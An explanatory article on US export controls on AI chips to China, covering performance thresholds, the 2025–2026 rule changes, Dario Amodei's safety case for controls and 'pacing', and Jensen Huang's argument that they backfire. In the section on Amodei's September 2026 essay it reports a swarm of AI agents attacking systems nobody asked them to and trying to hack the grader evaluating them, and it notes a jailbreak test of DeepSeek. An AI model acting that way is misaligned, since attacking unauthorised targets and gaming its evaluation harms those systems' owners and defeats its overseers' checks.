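# US chip export controls on China as a policy for reducing AI risk

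## What the controls restrict and how they have changed since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale of its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to listed countries or users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. BIS justified the first chip controls on military and human-rights grounds, but some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have since embraced them as a safety policy, most prominently Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the controls strengthened Chinese chipmakers, and other critics fear that they speed up an arms race. The United States has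 changed which chips the rules cover almost every year, sometimes tightening the limits and sometimes loosening them.

### Why chips are the point of control

Training an AI model requires an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and each use of the trained model requires additional operations. Specialised chips provide this computing power, usually called compute. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, connect tens of thousands of these chips or more in data centres. Research ideas and trained models can be sent abroad electronically, but enough chips to fill a data centre have to be shipped as freight.

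Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines for the finest patterns. Companies throughout this supply chain use American software and equipment. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore require a licence for goods that foreign factories make with certain US technology, including chips that never enter the United States.

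The chip rules apply to the whole of China because controls aimed only at its armed forces would not work. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that under China's strategy of "military-civil fusion" the best commercial AI is always available to the military, so a sale to a private company may amount to a sale to the military.

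### The 2022 limits and the chips that fitted under them

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, was at least 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set a presumption of denial for most licence applications. Its stated reasons were that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. They did not include loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop them.

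The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a designer could escape it by lowering one of them. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip until 2022, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia made the A800 for China with the same processing speed but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later cut down the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, and it could legally export both chips. In *Where the Chips Fall*, CSIS argued that BIS was wrong to treat link speed as a chokepoint and had underestimated how far a developer could get by running large numbers of weaker chips together, even inefficiently.

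### Total processing performance and the 2023 revision

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link-speed test. In its place it put two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The formula for the first is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second. Each step computes A × B + C, and these steps make up most of an AI model's computation. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet multiplied by the bit length. BIS uses the theoretical peak speed, summed across all the processing units on the chip, and ignores speed-ups that depend on skipping zeros. If a chip can work at several bit lengths,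 BIS uses the highest TPP.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. This is more than three times the main limit, which BIS kept at 4,800. The chip's TPP is the same at 8 bits because it runs about twice as fast.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop customers from buying many small chips, each below the limit, and combining them to get the same computing power. A data-centre chip now fell into the strictest category at 4,800 TPP whatever its density, or at 1,600 TPP if its density reached 5.92. A second category covered weaker chips with either 2,400 to 4,800 TPP and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these chips to China without a full licence by notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for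 any objection.

Applied to Nvidia's published specifications, the two rules give these results:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Controlled for China, 2022 rule | Controlled for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
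| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold and its performance density is just below 3.2, so it falls outside both parts of the weaker category. Nvidia gave it fast memory and a fast link to other chips, neither of which BIS measured under the new rule. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a finished model, but less for training one.

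BIS also began requiring licences for exports to more countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated. It had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it worried about diversion, which means moving chips to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful.

### Chips and the machines that make them

These limits all concern what China can buy, while separate controls on chip-making equipment concern what it can produce for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced both in the same document in October 2022, when it also began to require licences for Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. It split the chip and equipment controls into two rules in 2023. In December 2024, BIS added more types of equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.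 According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, BIS also added 140 organisations to its Entity List of restricted parties and offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls. Their cooperation matters more for equipment than for chips, since ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese.

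The two kinds of control also work at different speeds. A shipment of chips adds to China's compute within months. A lithography machine may take years to yield results, but it can then keep producing chips for a long time. A government can loosen one kind of control and keep the other. The loosening in 2025 and early 2026 applied to finished chips.

### From worldwide licences to H200 sales

That loosening followed the most ambitious version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, described its two main parts as a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on the weights (the numbers a model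 learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. The replacement was slow to come, and exporters could not be sure which parts of the older guidance still applied. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under the 2023 rule, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

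Policy on individual chips changed more abruptly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to avoid that requirement, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales.

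In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the payment as a tariff.

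The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule of 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but Nvidia's later Blackwell chips exceed them. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay any American order, and that its total shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of what it had shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, so exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia,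 for example, still faced a presumption of denial.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

That subsidiary had an easier option in remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad. For years BIS did not treat this as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traced this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully train models on chips that Nvidia could not lawfully ship to it. BIS had seen the problem by October 2023, when it asked cloud companies for comments on possible rules. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology) called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

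An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

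The law firm Morrison Foerster set out the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together, so splitting a customer's work among them does not avoid the threshold. Operators that already provided this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

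The 12,000,000 TPP threshold equals about 758 H100-class chips at 15,824 TPP each, or about 333 of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip of roughly 36,000 TPP. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP, to train its V3 model in 2024. The threshold allows ordinary business computing and modest AI research without a licence, but even a training run of DeepSeek's size would need one.

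The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. In the same document, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

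BIS requires a licence to move the chips, and its decision depends on who will use them. It did not declare renting to be an export, so the rule seems not to cover chips that a data centre in the United States buys domestically, even if the customer is Chinese. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, which would give BIS direct authority over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would address smuggling by requiring controlled chips to carry a means of verifying their location.

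China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule on 17 November. The same day, on Nvidia's first earnings call since Huang's resignation, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included no further sales. Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) that she gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, so it is unclear whether Nvidia, Washington or Beijing stopped the shipments. She also did not say how many chips the company had sold. At an assumed $30,000 each, the sales would amount to about 80,000 H200s, or fewer if they included other equipment.

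## The case that controls reduce AI risk

The safety case for the chip controls comes mostly from outside the government, since BIS did not cite loss of control over AI when it wrote the rules. Dario Amodei has made this case at the greatest length. In January 2025 he defended the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead of China. By late 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he valued the controls because they would let American companies do so without losing their lead.

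### Why cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips

In early January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for stronger chip controls in an op-ed. They wrote that China's best AI chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. Weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks at a lower cost, which made it seem that the controls had failed. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

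Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that efficiency gains don't help a country with few chips catch up with one that has many, because both can use them. He began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Better algorithms and hardware lower these costs, so a developer might reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such gains cut the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold each year. But smarter models are so valuable to developers that they still spend as much as before, or more, to train better ones.

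On this view, DeepSeek was roughly on trend. Its V3 model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. Its later R1 model added a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. All companies were still spending little on that stage, so several could produce good results cheaply. Amodei expected this to end as spending rose.

Amodei used the same curve to forecast that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have the chips. If China had them too, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. The world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, if China could not get them. The United States and its allies might then make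 their lead last, because AI systems can help to build better ones. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep millions of chips out of China. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

### How the forecasts have fared

The expected date of transformative AI has slipped by about a year. In the policy paper *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic expected it to have arrived by 2028. The forecast about Chinese chips has been more accurate. Anthropic cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

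The unipolar world has not arrived, however. Anthropic put American models only "several months" ahead, which is surprisingly little given the difference in chip production. If training efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 years) to reach the leader's present level through efficiency alone. By the same estimate, a seven-month gap would mean the leader had only about 2.2 times as much compute.

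Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies smuggled chips, rented them in South-East Asia and copied American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In 2025 Amodei expressly took no position on distillation, and when he argued about whether China could get millions of chips, he did not consider chips that Chinese companies might rent abroad. He may also have underestimated smuggling. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Amodei also did not foresee that the US government would approve sales of the H200 chip to China.

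This explanation may well be right, but it is hard to test because its supporters can attribute a small gap to loopholes and a large one to the controls. The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test. If rented chips have kept Chinese developers close, the gap should widen once they lose access to those chips.

### From staying ahead to slowing down

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would continue if democracies stopped. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* listed chip controls on China among his remedies. He saw room for modest restraint if democracies denied China chips for a few years, because they could spend the extra time building AI more carefully.

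In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for broader and tighter controls, mandatory tests of frontier models, and a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

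Amodei adopted their word in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Two things had convinced him that the industry must slow down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

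His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
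3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and that the evaluators confirm they have done so. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

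Dario Amodei proposed an AI slowdown "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). He warned that if American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also wanted action against distillation and better security at AI companies.

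The September plan fits poorly with Amodei's argument of 2025, when he hoped that the United States could make its lead durable by using AI to build better AI. He now saw that process as a main source of danger, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he proposed legal limits on its speed. A country that obeys such limits gives up its fastest way of extending a lead and depends more on holding its rival back, so chip controls became more important to his case.

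In the November essay, Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also backed three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Six days later he said he would support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", but added "we should try" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*). He has never supported a pause by the United States alone.

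### Three separate arguments

Supporters of the controls often merge three arguments that depend on different assumptions.

**Denying power to an autocracy.** Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this check on them. In his June essay, Amodei adds a military danger, comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Both dangers would exist even if AI always did what its owners wanted. The argument depends on AI being obedient, since a drone army is no use to a government that cannot control it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes that China's AI will remain a tool of the state.

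Part of this argument concerns loss of control. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, meaning the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, while American companies were "carefully preventing" them. As evidence, Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But that test measured how easily people can misuse a model, not whether the model would turn against its developers. Shultz disputes the claim that American companies were carefully preventing alignment risks, pointing out that OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of "concerning" behaviour by its own models.

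Export controls could gain time for safety work. A developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip tests, and its government has a reason not to require them. A longer lead lets both be more careful. This could directly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work.

**Slowing AI everywhere.** In December Amodei listed chip controls among the measures that could slow AI worldwide, alongside national regulation and limits on distillation, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). Slower progress would leave more time to prevent loss of control. But controls on China do little by themselves to slow frontier AI while American companies lead its development. When chips are scarce, the controls may speed it up, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China can go to American data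 centres instead.

The controls could still slow AI everywhere if they helped bring about an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling as leverage for a mutual deal. That works only if Washington is willing to relax the controls in return. Someone who supports the controls to deny power to an autocracy would want to keep them indefinitely.

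### How much time a lead provides

A simple calculation shows what the argument about time requires. Suppose the leader is L months ahead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. It slows to a fraction p of that pace while its rival moves at a fraction r. The gap shrinks by r − p each month, so the rival draws level after

t = L / (r − p) months, provided that r is greater than p.

If the leader slows to a fraction p of full speed for t months, it makes p × t months of progress and gains (1 − p) × t months for safety work compared with going at full speed.

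*Illustration: a seven-month lead, with the leader at half its normal pace (L = 7, p = 0.5)*

| Rival's pace (r) | Months until the rival draws level | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 14 | 7 |
| 0.79 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 28 | 14 |
| 0.65 | 47 | 23 |
| 0.50 | Never | No limit |

If the rival keeps its normal pace, a leader that is L months ahead gains exactly L months, however much it slows down. Slowing down more only uses up the lead sooner. To get Amodei's extra year or two from a seven-month lead at half speed, the United States would have to hold China to between 79% (for one extra year) and 65% (for two) of its normal pace. China's normal pace already reflects four years of controls, so the controls would have to become tighter or work better.

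The formula leaves out several things, some of which help the leader. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too if those models improved more slowly, as the AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier*. In that case r falls along with p. But a thief who copied the weights of the best American model could erase much of the lead in a day. The formula also assumes a steady normal pace, although Amodei's main worry is that progress is accelerating. And p describes the whole American frontier, so it hardly changes if one company slows while its domestic competitors don't.

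The calculation also shows why some people who worry about loss of control think a lead can't be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead (Lifland 2026). To gain five years from a seven-month lead at half speed, the United States would need China to slow to about 56% of its normal pace, almost as much as the United States would. That seems unlikely without an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, and would turn to slowing China down only if the talks failed.

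### Whether American companies have used their lead for caution

Until the autumn of 2026 there was little sign of a deliberate slowdown. In September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei's essay appeared days later. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rival executives welcomed the essay, President Trump called it a hoax and nobody slowed down that week.

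Being ahead seems to have helped in one earlier case. In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic says that Firefox, one of the products its partners tested, had more security bugs fixed in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had been equally advanced, defenders might not have had that head start. This is good evidence that a lead can reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but fixing these bugs does not make the model itself easier to control.

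In *Anthropic CEO: Unless the World Pauses AI Together, We Won't Stop Either*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, Yang (2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company was also moving more than 100 employees to safety, alignment and monitoring, and trying out a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

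These steps involve a real sacrifice, but six weeks is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and the steps were partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic's delay also does not require OpenAI or Google to wait. Amodei says no company can control the pace of frontier development alone, so he wants legislation and coordination between companies. Controls on China are therefore not enough by themselves, because a longer lead over DeepSeek does not ease the competition between American companies.

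Some writers doubt that the United States needs a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and argues that safety rules would not make the country lose its lead. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, given that only American companies can produce a frontier model. If they are right, the United States has had enough of a lead to slow down but has not been willing to. Controls could then lengthen the lead without making anyone more careful.

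### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would profit from many of the policies that Amodei recommends. Chip controls and limits on distillation weaken Chinese developers, and Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported by Stan. A slowdown could also benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to go public. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

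Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds this true of some decisions and not of others. A better reply is that Amodei also asks for rules that would burden his own company. He wants outside evaluators inside Anthropic, mandatory audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company that cared only about holding back Chinese competitors would not need to take these positions. But Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage", so his plan is an imperfect test of what Anthropic would give up.

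Whether the controls work does not depend on Amodei's motives, and some of his critics support the controls too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", but he favours the three chip bills. Lifland wants a pause that Amodei rejects, but would still try to slow China down if Beijing refused a deal.

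## Jensen Huang's case that controls backfire, and whether they have slowed China

From 2025 until he left Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued that the controls were strengthening the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. When Washington bans Nvidia's best chips, he reasoned, Chinese data centres buy from Chinese companies, which improve with the help of those sales and Beijing's support. Chinese developers then rewrite their programs for Chinese chips and abandon CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's hardware. In his account, the United States loses both revenue and the influence it had while Chinese researchers, who he says make up about half of the world's AI researchers, built on American technology.

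At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. In October he put it at zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He repeated that figure in 2026 and said the policy had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

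Huang also objected to comparing AI chips with nuclear weapons. His argument that a country gains influence by winning market share assumes that chips are ordinary commercial goods, since it wouldn't apply to nuclear weapons. But the case for controls doesn't depend on the comparison. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at Biden's National Security Council and had earlier negotiated with Russia on nuclear arms, told Mallaby that AI is the strategic technology of this century, as nuclear technology was of the last, but that the two are not otherwise alike.

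Nvidia had a commercial interest in Huang's conclusion, because the rules shut it out of what he called the world's second-largest computer market. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia announced it that day. On 17 November the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls, to which its trade compliance team will report (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*).

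### Why Chinese buyers left Nvidia

Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Eric Xu of Huawei said in autumn 2026 that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to gain the most.

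This shift began before the 2022 ban, however. Beijing published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that included chips, in 2015, and Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018. The United States cut Huawei off from advanced chip technology in 2019, according to The Daily Upside's *Huawei’s Chip Plans*. Huang could count the 2019 cutoff as evidence for his side, since it was also an American restriction, but it can't explain plans that Beijing and Huawei had already made.

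Beijing has also refused Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. In 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told companies not to buy chips Nvidia had designed to meet US rules. When President Trump approved the H200, Beijing attached conditions to imports to protect its drive for self-reliance, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also cites Beijing's push for self-reliance as a cause of Nvidia's retreat. So the fall in Nvidia's share from 95% to zero was partly China's choice, and lifting the ban would not restore it.

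Huang's defenders can reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Washington eases its controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses". The reversals over the H20 and H200 support his claim. Controls that keep changing give Chinese companies a reason to switch suppliers but don't reliably deny them chips.

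### How many chips Huawei can make

More customers help Huawei only if it can make more chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million much more powerful ones. Measured by total processing performance, Huawei's output will equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will produce. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

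Epoch reached its estimate by asking how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the US restrictions of December 2024 took effect. In Epoch's central estimate, Huawei gets its 1.5 million chips from these sources:

- 750,000 use slower memory of another kind.
- 430,000 use what remains of the stockpile, plus memory that smugglers brought in during 2025.
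- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories.
- 80,000 use other smuggled memory.

Epoch is unsure of the exact mix, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported the same total. The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch thinks that if Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a lower estimate of Huawei's output. David Feith cites its projection that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chip, in 2026. One B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so this is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's figure.

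Huawei's newest chip is also weaker than the one before it. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has about 76% of the H100's performance, but TSMC reportedly made many of its processors and South Korean companies made the memory. The newer Ascend 950 relies much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and has only about half the H100's performance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* found this drop in performance in Huawei's published plans.

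Huang once said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim that McGuire disputed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

These limits weaken Huang's argument for the next few years. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra ones do little to raise its output while it lacks memory and chipmaking equipment. The equipment controls therefore prevent much of the damage he expects from the chip controls. In the longer run he may be right, because revenue from a protected home market can pay for new factories. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its current output, but less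 than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Selling H200s, by contrast, adds to China's compute immediately. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 has the same processor as the H100, so each counts as about one H100-equivalent. The sales figures below are again based on an assumed price of $30,000 per H200.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide output, 2026 | 23,000,000 |
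| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | about 80,000 |
| The same sales continued for a year | about 320,000 |

At that rate, licensed imports added more than a third to what Huawei was producing. McGuire thought H200 sales could equal everything China makes in a year. By Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, that would take about 880,000 H200s, worth about $26 billion. The H200 also has faster memory than Huawei's chips and runs Nvidia's software, so the table probably understates its value to a Chinese developer.

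### Software, revenue and influence

Huang's argument about software is stronger, although CANN is still far less mature than CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch still thinks CANN could improve, because developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to make Ascend work, and the faults they find help Huawei fix its software and design better chips. Huawei opened CANN's development to outside programmers in September 2026, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

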